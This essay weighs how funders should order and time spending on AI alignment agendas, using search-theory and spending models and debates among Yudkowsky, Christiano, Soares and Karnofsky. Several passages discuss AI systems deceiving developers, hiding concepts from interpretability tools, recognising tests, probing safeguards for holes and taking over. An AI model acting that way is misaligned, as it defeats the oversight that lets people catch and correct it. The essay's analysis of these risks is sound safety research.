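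That advice follows from the arithmetic, but the table it relies on is weak evidence. The table records the two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and includes no estimate of how likely any of the seven conditions is. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent with the text. In the table, the researchers mark iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they warn that it may be prone to both.

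The analysis also covers only part of the choice between interpretability, formal verification and evals. Dung and Mai set evals aside, and Scientist AI is their only example of a system designed to be safe from the start. Interpretability and evals plausibly share a weakness, because a model capable enough to recognise a test might also learn to hide what its internals reveal. A proof about the software that confines a model would depend on the specification but not on the model's honesty. If so, formal verification could be worth more as part of a portfolio than we would expect from its chance of success alone.

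### Which agenda to try first

A funder who can wait for results can back options one at a time. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for trying them. In the model, each option is a closed box with a known cost of opening and known odds of what is inside. The searcher can stop at any point and keeps only the best prize found so far.

Each box has a reservation price, z, the value of a prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent about opening the box. Suppose a box costs c to open, contains a prize worth V with probability p, and is otherwise empty. Opening it improves on a prize worth z by p × (V − z) on average. Setting that equal to c gives z = V − c/p. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of z and stop when the best prize found exceeds the z of every unopened box.

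Suppose agenda A takes 5 units of the budget and has a 10% chance of producing a payoff of 100, and agenda B takes 2 units and has an 80% chance of producing a payoff of 40.

| | Cost | Chance of success | Value if successful | Expected value after cost | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10% | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 80% | 40 | 30 | 37.5 |

A should go first, even though its expected value is much lower. If A succeeds, the funder can stop without paying for B. If B goes first and succeeds, A is still worth trying, because its z of 50 is higher than the 40 in hand. Starting with A saves B's cost of 2 one time in ten, so the plan is worth 32 with A first and 31.8 with B first.

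Weitzman's general lesson was that risky options with large payoffs deserve early investigation. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal even when the searcher learns along the way, for a large class of learning rules. But Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if the boxes' contents are correlated. Opening one box then also teaches the searcher about closely related boxes, which is another reason to test a widely shared assumption early.

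### Deadlines

The rule assumes that the funder can come back to B. If there is time for only one project, the funder should choose B, which is worth 30, over A, which is worth 5. Weitzman's own example has the same reversal. If there is time to develop both technologies, starting with the risky one is worth 56.3 and starting with the safer one is worth 55.9, but if there is time for only one, the safer technology is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7.

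In both examples, the order of the projects matters very little when time is plentiful, but choosing the wrong order loses a great deal if time runs out. A funder choosing between A and B should start with B if there is more than a 0.8% chance of having to stop after one project. The exact figure depends on these numbers, but someone who takes seriously the possibility of very capable AI within a year or two shouldn't put a long shot first merely because it has the higher z.

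Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* that Weitzman's order can do arbitrarily badly when each box has its own deadline. In one version of their example, two boxes each have a 1% chance of containing 100, and each costs about 0.99 to open. Box 1 otherwise contains 1 and can only be opened first. Box 2 is otherwise empty, costs slightly less and can be opened later. Box 2 has the higher reservation price, 1.01 against 1.00, so Weitzman's rule opens it first, and box 1 can then no longer be opened. The expected gain is about 0.01, compared with 1 from opening box 1.

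They propose choosing a set of projects that can all start before their deadlines, fixing the order in advance, and accepting the first result that is good enough. If the funder picks the right set and standard, this guarantees at least half of what the best possible strategy would achieve. They also prove that no plan with a fixed order can guarantee more than about 78% of what that strategy would achieve, even if all the deadlines are the same, so a funder may do better by choosing each project based on the results so far.

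Research projects also take time, and a finding can lose value while the funder keeps looking. An interpretability tool for this year's models may be less useful on next year's. *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) allows for both, and for costs and prizes that change over time. Finding the best strategy is then NP-hard, and the paper's efficient method for the general case guarantees only about a twentieth of the best possible value. That is a worst-case guarantee, and a funder with three agendas could compare the possible plans directly, though estimating the inputs would be harder.

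### When progress gives no signal

In Weitzman's model, paying to open a box reveals everything about it. Research funders usually try to learn about a project in stages, giving a small grant first and a larger one if the results are promising. This works only if the early results reveal something about the eventual outcome.

Suppose an agenda needs 2 units of money for its first stage and 8 for its second, and has a 20% chance of producing something worth 40. Funding both stages costs 10 and returns 8 on average, so a funder who learns nothing from the first stage shouldn't start. If the first stage reveals for certain whether the agenda will work, the funder pays the other 8 only one time in five, and the expected gain is 4.4 after costs. Even a mediocre signal can justify starting. If every agenda that will succeed looks promising after the first stage, but so do half of those that will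 fail, the expected gain is still 1.2.

Pure threshold research may show no sign of progress until it succeeds. Finishing most of the pieces doesn't necessarily mean success is close, because one piece may contain nearly all the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt points out. Interpretability could be in this position by the strictest measures of understanding, on which every technique still scores zero.

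A funder in this position learns only that the threshold is higher than the amount spent so far. What that implies depends on what the funder believed at the start. In the earlier example, the range ran from $10 million to $10 billion. If $5 billion has been spent without success, a funder who was certain that the threshold lay in that range must now believe that the next $5 billion will succeed. A funder who began with a 50% chance that the problem was insoluble, but otherwise agreed about the range, should now put that chance at 91%. For this funder, the next $5 billion has only a 9% chance of succeeding. Both funders have watched the same research fail, and they can't tell from its record which of their starting assumptions was right.

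Researchers might sometimes cross the threshold without noticing. If nobody could independently establish when a model was lying, a lie detector good enough to trust would look much like one that was nearly good enough. Not seeing a success would then be weaker evidence that none had happened, and a rule that ends the search at the first good result would be useless. In that case, the funder may need to pay for a better way to measure results before paying for more research.

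## Arguments over whether partial progress on alignment counts

Whether alignment research has a threshold depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen and on what an unfinished method could do to prevent it. Longtime alignment researchers disagree sharply about both and argue mostly from analogy.

### A failure that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what broke. That stops working once a single AI failure could kill or permanently disempower everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) called the first use of an AI that dangerous the "first critical try". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) On this view, a method that would have worked after one more round of repairs is worth almost nothing, because nobody could make those repairs after the failure.

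Yudkowsky made the case again with examples from engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. NASA's Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the probe, had flown others before it and understood the physics extremely well. Yudkowsky says the mission "almost worked", and that getting a project like this to really work is much harder than getting it to almost work.

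These examples show what a step looks like but not how common steps are. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also relies on accidents in reactors and spacecraft. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) objects that the book never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) cites the moon landing as a first try that succeeded, after a lot of practice at lower stakes.

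### Learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand by building and studying small models of alignment failures, and by trying to meet standards of interpretability that nobody meets yet. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities rise, so that good behaviour never has to hold through a single huge jump in capabilities.

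Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people will learn, only that they will learn enough. France, for example, learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line accordingly. Its commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to respond. They were wrong, and Germany conquered France. Yudkowsky also says that lending someone ten dollars won't tell you whether to trust them with a billion. An experiment on an AI that can't kill anyone likewise differs from the real case, where the AI can.

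In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, alignment researcher Sam Marks describes the dispute as quantitative. Marks expects preparation with weaker AIs to reduce the overall risk substantially, by an amount that depends on how much time people have and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. That description seems right to me, but neither side has a number for how much of this preparation would carry over to the stronger AIs.

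### How much a doubling of the odds is worth

Yudkowsky measures progress by the log-odds of survival because he thinks humanity's chances are so close to zero that even a large improvement barely changes the percentage. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped line called the logistic success curve. Each doubling of the odds covers the same distance along the horizontal axis, but it raises the chance of success much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

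| Chance of success | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Suppose each unit of research doubles the odds of success, starting from a 1% chance. The first unit adds 1 percentage point and the seventh adds 17, taking the chance from 39% to 56%. This S-shaped return follows from the assumption that every unit multiplies the odds by the same amount, so it isn't evidence that research works that way. A breakthrough could take the chance from 1% to 11%, which would multiply the odds by twelve.

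The curve explains how two people can agree about the quality of some research but disagree about its value. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an older interview, Christiano guessed that getting everything in order might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. One more person might achieve a thousandth of that, reducing the risk by 1 in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the odds of success. For someone who puts the chance of success at 1%, doubling the odds adds only about 1 percentage point.

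### How many times a method has to work

Irreversible failure creates a threshold when a method has to work many times in a row, but not by itself. If there is only one dangerous occasion, cutting the chance of failure from 80% to 70% is worth as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Marks describes a repeated risk, with some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability until people can hand the problem to AIs that will deal with it properly.

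The table gives the chance of surviving every occasion, assuming that the risk is the same each time and that failures are independent.

| Risk on each occasion | One occasion | Five occasions | Fifty occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

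If there are fifty separate chances to fail, reducing the risk on each from 80% to 10% achieves almost nothing, while reducing it from 10% to 1% achieves a great deal. If there is only one chance to fail, the first reduction is worth far more than the second. Fifty chances are little worse than one if the same hidden weakness determines the outcome every time. Anyone who believes in a threshold therefore needs to explain why there will be many separate chances to fail, or why modest research can't reduce the risk on even one.

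### Plans that miss the hard part

Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason of the second kind. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will rapidly extend to new areas, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. A plan that works well until then may be no help afterwards.

One such plan is to train a second AI to report what the first one knows, so supervisors can catch deceptive thoughts and train them away. Soares objects that just as the first AI becomes dangerous, it may develop concepts the second can't read. He compares the second AI to a scanner for the brains of evolving animals, which might decode what they see but be of little use once they start thinking about abstract mathematics.

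Soares thinks interpretability would solve the hard part only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the jump, the AI were of a kind that people could point at a chosen goal, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He doubts all three conditions. He still wants more interpretability research, because tools that fall short of this would make other plans work better. So even a leading critic of current plans gives interpretability partial credit, provided somebody finds a plan it can help.

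He also says he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each of which would solve a large part of the problem if it worked. Even if each of a hundred independent agendas had only a 1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. Believing that most research misses the hard part can therefore be a reason to spread money widely, as long as it goes to long shots aimed at that part.

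### When outcomes are all or nothing

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, starts from the claim that outcomes cluster at total success and existential catastrophe, with little in between. Worley concludes that researchers should, all else equal, prefer false negatives (ignoring a research programme that would have worked) to false positives (pursuing one that unexpectedly fails), because a false negative delays the benefits of AI, while a false positive could lead to existential catastrophe.

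This argument applies better to deploying AI than to funding research. A research programme that fails in the laboratory wastes its budget, but it causes a catastrophe only if somebody relies on it. Bimodal outcomes also don't imply that research pays off only past a threshold, because research could gradually raise the chance of the good outcome.

Even for deployment, the argument assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a delay. If waiting is safe, a developer should go ahead only when its safety scheme has less than a 1% chance of failing. Now suppose waiting carries a 20% chance that somebody less careful causes the catastrophe, and that going ahead would prevent this. The developer should then accept up to about a 21% chance of failure, and overlooking a scheme that would have worked is no longer a minor mistake.

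### Credit in easier worlds

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky is too confident about how hard the problem is. Society has put very little effort into alignment, and Christiano thinks MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its lack of success is weak evidence that alignment is nearly impossible. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, modest research could decide the outcome in the easier cases. Expected returns then rise gradually with effort, as they do for any threshold of unknown height.

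Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field stops growing and has no surprising insights. Models trained mainly to predict human writing might learn the idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little further training might get them to act on it. He thought the situation would probably get worse as developers rewarded models more for results over long tasks, which gives models more to gain from deceiving people. Developers have since moved in that direction, so alignment this easy looks less likely now.

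Yudkowsky warns against planning for a convenient world, because people who assume one hopeful thing tend to assume another when the next difficulty comes up. Three such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, leave less than a 3% chance that the plan applies. Christiano agrees and adds that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people will probably have guessed wrong about why. Both recommend trying to improve the log-odds.

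Funders can follow that advice and still value easier worlds, if they weight each world by its probability. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project doubles the odds of survival in the first case only, and another raises them by half in the second only. The first project raises the overall chance of survival by half a percentage point, and the second raises it by 5. Averaging the log-odds gains across the two cases would rank the first project higher, so a funder should calculate the overall chance of survival before converting it to log-odds.

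Even where alignment is easier, it can also fail for reasons that have little to do with research. A comment on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* says that optimists tend to ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists tend to ask whether they will. If companies ignore an adequate method, inventing a slightly better one may not help.

### Tools with holes in them

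Karnofsky compares imperfect safeguards to a bednet that has gaping holes but may still prevent malaria. For example, developers could train AIs to criticise other AIs, provoke bad behaviour in order to correct it, or train models on their own internal states.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) builds a strategy on the idea that developers might fail to align an early AGI at the first attempt, but catch the problem and correct it. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a child's first bowling ball in the lane when it would otherwise almost certainly end up in the gutter.

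Unlike a mosquito, however, a capable AI might study the net to find the hole. The means of correcting a system can also break. Yudkowsky cites the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in 1982 to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a fix. Detecting a problem also helps only if developers respond to it. Yudkowsky imagines an interpretability researcher warning managers that a model may be planning to deceive them. In his scenario, nobody knows what to do about it, competitors are close behind, and the project continues.

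Partial credit for detection tools therefore depends on how early they work. Bumpers are most useful for systems capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways but not yet capable enough to disable the bumpers.

### Present harms and unfinished work

Some alignment research helps with systems people already use. For example, a program meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays may instead learn to detect the chest drains doctors insert as treatment, because they are easier to see, and miss patients who still need one. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose exchange with Soares appears in his essay, worked on problems like this and hoped to build gradually toward methods for much more powerful AI.

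Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that the two problems may overlap as little as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Better X-ray software has value either way, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe should count that value separately. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy or injure their customers, so a donor's money may add less to that work.

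Unfinished research could also be useful to whoever continues it. Karnofsky thinks interpretability would suit large numbers of AIs doing research, because they could work through many narrow analyses quickly. Christiano expects AIs to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. An unfinished method would then be a useful starting point even if its human inventors never got it to work. Christiano concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs may fail where people did.

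The gain also depends on how much time the head start saves the AIs. If they could recreate ten years of human work in a week, that work would have saved only a week. A week might still matter a lot if the dangerous period lasts a few months. Human work that helps people check the AIs' results could also be worth more than the week it saves.

### When partial progress does harm

An incomplete safety method might even be worse than none. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If an AI failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, a safety measure that only delays the first failure does harm.

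Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 100. A measure that is equally likely to prevent the failure or only delay it raises the expected harm from 1 unit to 50. The measure reduces expected harm only if it prevents failure more than 99% of the time, so research that falls short of that has negative value.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, mitigators try to limit the damage, and holists say that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. The paper answers the optimists by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all harm takes much finer control than causing it.

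The holists have the better case, because the climber stops after her fall, but AI developers might repair the system and carry on after an early disaster. The late failure may then still happen. Suppose, in the example, that the late failure is certain unless the early disaster persuades people to stop. The measure is then worth having if it is about as likely as the early disaster would have been to prevent the late failure. People who expect a small disaster to halt AI development have much more reason to worry about this argument than people who don't.

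Safety work could also backfire by making a risky release acceptable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being catastrophically unsafe, and its developer will release it only if the risk seems to be below 5%. Without more research, the developer does not release the model. Researchers then invent a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and passes every safe one. A model that passes has a 4.8% chance of being unsafe, so the developer releases it. The research has raised the overall chance of catastrophe from zero to 4%.

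False assurance makes this worse. If the test catches only half of unsafe models but the developer believes it catches 90%, the developer will estimate the risk after a pass at 2.4% when it is 11%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 10%. The developer may also set the limit on the risk it will accept too high, because it earns the profits but bears only part of the danger.

But the developer might have released the model even without a test. If that release were certain, the risk without a test would be 20%, and either test would reduce it. The accurate test lowers the overall risk if the chance of an untested release is above 20%, and the misleading test does if that chance is above 50%. Christiano expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, which suggests that many won't wait for a solution.

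Research can also make developers more cautious. Karnofsky hopes that a convincing demonstration of danger could lead to standards and monitoring. A test that exposes a bad model can also stop its release. The risk of harm is greatest when research reassures a developer who would otherwise have waited. Before paying for such work, a funder should ask what the developer would do without it.

### What would favour each side

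A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. People can gather evidence on the last question now.

| What to observe | Would favour a threshold | Would favour partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| A safety method moves to a much more capable model | It stops working without warning | It keeps working, or weakens about as much as researchers predicted |
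| AIs begin to deceive their developers | People find out only after serious harm | Early attempts are clumsy, and fixes for them last |
| Several imperfect tools examine the same unsafe models | They all miss the same ones | They miss different ones |
| AI researchers take over an unfinished method | They discard it and start again | They finish it sooner than they would have from scratch |

If partial progress had negative value, we would instead see developers release models they had been holding back, citing safety results that later turned out to be wrong. If developers release models on the same schedule whatever the results, safety research does little to encourage releases, though it may not restrain them either.

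Good results so far would not settle whether there is a threshold. Soares says his view doesn't predict much more warning than people already have, so it is compatible with methods working well on every model before the jump. Christiano complains that predictions that apply only at some later point are very hard to check. A sudden failure in a weaker model would be stronger evidence for a threshold than another success would be against one. Funders can look for such failures by testing each method on the most capable model available before paying to extend it.

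## Models of when to spend, and the case for waiting for AI researchers

A funder who has chosen an agenda must also decide when to pay for it. Money held for a year earns interest, and people may know better by then what to spend it on, but money left unspent when dangerous AI arrives has bought no safety. The choice is harder now that AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves. If they can do it well and cheaply, the funder might do best to save the money to pay for their research.

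### Spending down one pot of money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influencing how people develop AI. The rest earns interest.

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with steeply diminishing returns within any one year. New research is proportional to the year's spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling that spending produces only 23% more research. Research also goes out of date at an assumed 3% a year. Influence loses half its value in under three years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

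The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is, S. If AGI arrives at that point, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is the logistic success curve again. It reaches 50% when S equals S₀, and l sets its steepness. The funder weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and discounts it by 2% a year for other events that could make the work useless. The funder then looks for the spending plan with the highest total.

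Cook and Corlouer define an easy, a medium and a hard problem by the steepness l and by q, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The extra preparedness needed to raise that chance to 50% is ln((1 − q) ÷ q) ÷ l. The last three columns show the best yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a rough share of the funder's capital, for three median AGI arrival dates.

| Problem | Chance of success today | Extra preparedness for a 50% chance | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2050 |
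|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The best spending rates range from roughly 5% to 35% a year, whereas funders were spending 3% or less at the time. Greater difficulty raises the best rate when AGI is close and lowers it when AGI is far off. Cook and Corlouer don't explain this reversal directly, but the S-curve probably accounts for it.

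If AGI is close, savings have little time to grow, so a funder with a hard problem has to buy as much preparedness as possible right away. An easy problem needs only 5.5 units, after which each dollar does less, so the funder can keep some money in case AGI comes late. If AGI is decades away, a funder with a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where spending barely changes the outcome, and does better to let the money grow until it can pay for the steep part. A funder with an easy problem can already afford the steep part.

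In one of their runs, the chance of success today is only 0.1%, and the steep part of the curve begins far beyond what the funder can soon afford. The best plan is to save, even though the funder expects AGI around 2030. The funder gives up on the most likely case, because no amount of work it could afford by then would make much difference, and bets on AGI arriving later than expected.

The best plan beats spending a flat 4% a year by 39% for a medium problem with AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with AGI around 2050.

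### A threshold in preparedness but not in money

Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting budget, which they put at $4 billion. The score is the chance of success after weighting and discounting.

| Starting budget | Score | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 | – | – |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.225 | 0.006 |
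| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.351 | 0.001 |

Each tenfold increase in the budget adds more than the one before, but each extra dollar adds less. The last column shows ordinary diminishing returns and no sign of a threshold, although success is S-shaped in preparedness, because the steep diminishing returns to each year's spending flatten the early bend of the S. The bend could reappear if money turned into research more efficiently, so an argument that alignment has a threshold can't guide grants until it also accounts for how efficiently money turns into research.

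The figures are out of date. Cook warned that some inputs had received about five minutes' thought. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks of the post. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. The reasoning about when to save still holds. A funder should save if the steep part is out of reach and time is plentiful, and spend otherwise.

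*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the payoff from safety research as a strict threshold. Humanity goes extinct unless it completes enough research before AGI arrives, and nobody knows how much is enough. The funder chooses a spending rate once a decade and also values any money left over afterwards. If the median AGI date is 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, and if it is a century away, the best rate is zero for the first fifty years.

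Those low rates come partly from the value of leftover money. An earlier version of the model, which counted only survival, sometimes called for spending everything at once. In a comment below the essay, its author applies the model to people instead of money. Suppose the field has 1% of the workers it needs, recruitment and training can expand it by 20% a year, and the median AGI date is 2050. The best plan is then to only recruit and train until 2050. That plan leaves about an even chance that AGI arrives before the research begins, so a distant threshold can push a model very far towards waiting.

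### Which kinds of work to do first

Whether to spend now or save also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. The researcher might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or spend years on something that better tools would later make easy. Work that builds skills, attracts people or changes a field's direction is worth more when done early, because its benefits have longer to accumulate.

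Ord gave one reason to start the research itself early. Some work has serial depth, meaning each stage has to finish before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Spending more money at the end can't speed up such work. Ord was least certain about this factor, and noted that examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows when AI will arrive, and that if it comes soon, only people already working on the problem can help. Cotton-Barratt compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with one aimed at the fifty years after that. The ratio of their values is the product of three terms:

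- how likely early AI is relative to late AI;
- how useful today's work would be in the early case relative to the late one;
- how much total work the late case will receive relative to the early one.

The last term comes from Cotton-Barratt's usual assumption of logarithmic returns. The median guesses from a few colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late one. In a second version, which assumed that work done now attracts more work later, the early case was worth 0.66 times as much as the late one.

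Individual guesses for the last term ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the 3.3 is only a rough indication. A threshold could also reverse the argument, since work on the early case may be too neglected to reach it. People who want to prepare for early AI therefore have to believe either that partial progress has value or that the threshold is low enough to reach in time.

### When safety knowledge scales the danger down

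In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that every bit of safety research has some value. The model covers the 18 months in which one company's AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The company normally devotes 50% of its computing power (compute) to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

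The danger at any moment is what it would be without safety research, multiplied by e^(−S), where S is now the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves all later danger. At the normal 5% share, that takes about eight months.

The chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 75% if the company keeps to its normal shares. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of research to match the group's judgement that a stricter regime would cut the risk to 40%. The results therefore depend on the assumption that safety research works well, and don't test it.

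Gan then lets the company move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Capability research keeps its full 50% share, so AI advances on the same dates as before.

| Share of compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
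| 26% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, then less in several steps | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three plans, so better timing accounts for almost 7 of the 24 points. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose little when the company diverts compute from them early, because its models are weaker then and it has less compute to run them on.

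Even this smooth model can produce something like a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the safety knowledge is available from the start. A 75% chance of catastrophe means a total hazard of ln 4, and each halving of the hazard raises the chance of survival to its square root.

| Times research halves the danger | Survival in Gan's scenario | Survival if the danger starts eight times as high |
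|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 71% | 6% |
| 3 | 84% | 25% |
| 4 | 92% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 71% |

The first halving adds the most in the middle column but almost nothing in the right-hand column, where the fourth adds 25 points. The research is equally effective in both columns, so a threshold in survival can come entirely from the initial level of danger.

A regulation can also create a threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits both the risk of catastrophe in any one month and how long a company may delay each advance. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. That would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its compute for safety, and the whole development period can last at most 30 months. If research is less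 than 57% as productive as assumed, the company therefore can't meet both limits, however it divides its compute.

### A safety threshold that AI can outrun

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms and a capability threshold that rises at a fixed speed. The threshold could represent the state of alignment research. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below it. Once that firm crosses it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may jump immediately.

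If the risk is the same at any distance above the line, research that raises the line partway towards the leading firm leaves today's risk unchanged, but it shortens any pause the firms take to let safety catch up. If the leader is 2 units above the line and the line rises by half a unit a year, the pause has to last four years. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance of surviving it is 67%. Research that closes half the gap cuts the pause to two years and raises that chance to 82%. If the firms never pause, the gap keeps growing and the same research achieves nothing.

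Fudenberg and Koh work out when profit-seeking firms would hold back voluntarily. In their model, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. With a constant hazard above the line, permanent restraint isn't an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), so the firms can't be relied on to hold back. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing isn't an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't. Between these two values, both permanent racing and permanent restraint can be equilibria.

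With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed. Faster alignment research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain.

Research that only makes it less dangerous to be above the line has the opposite effect. If g is one half and such research cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4, the firms lose their reason to hold back. They then race at a constant hazard of 0.4, which eventually leads to disaster, whereas staying at the line would have carried no risk. This conclusion follows from Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, though they don't draw it themselves, since nobody in their model can choose how much to spend on safety. The result resembles the earlier case in which a safety test leads a cautious developer to release a risky model.

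In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the threshold is instead an unknown level of technology that triggers disaster. Risk therefore accumulates smoothly as the firms advance, and a firm that stops adds no further risk.

If advanced AI is long delayed, many people alive today will die before they can benefit from it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs those deaths against the risk of launching too early, assuming that safety work reduces the risk gradually. An earlier launch is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, and when it is very slow, because waiting longer achieves little. If the risk instead fell in a single step, a delay that ended just before that step would lead to more deaths without making the launch safer.

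### How soon AI researchers might arrive

METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (November 2026), METR found that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and a 2,000-hour working year in about 22 months.

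*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

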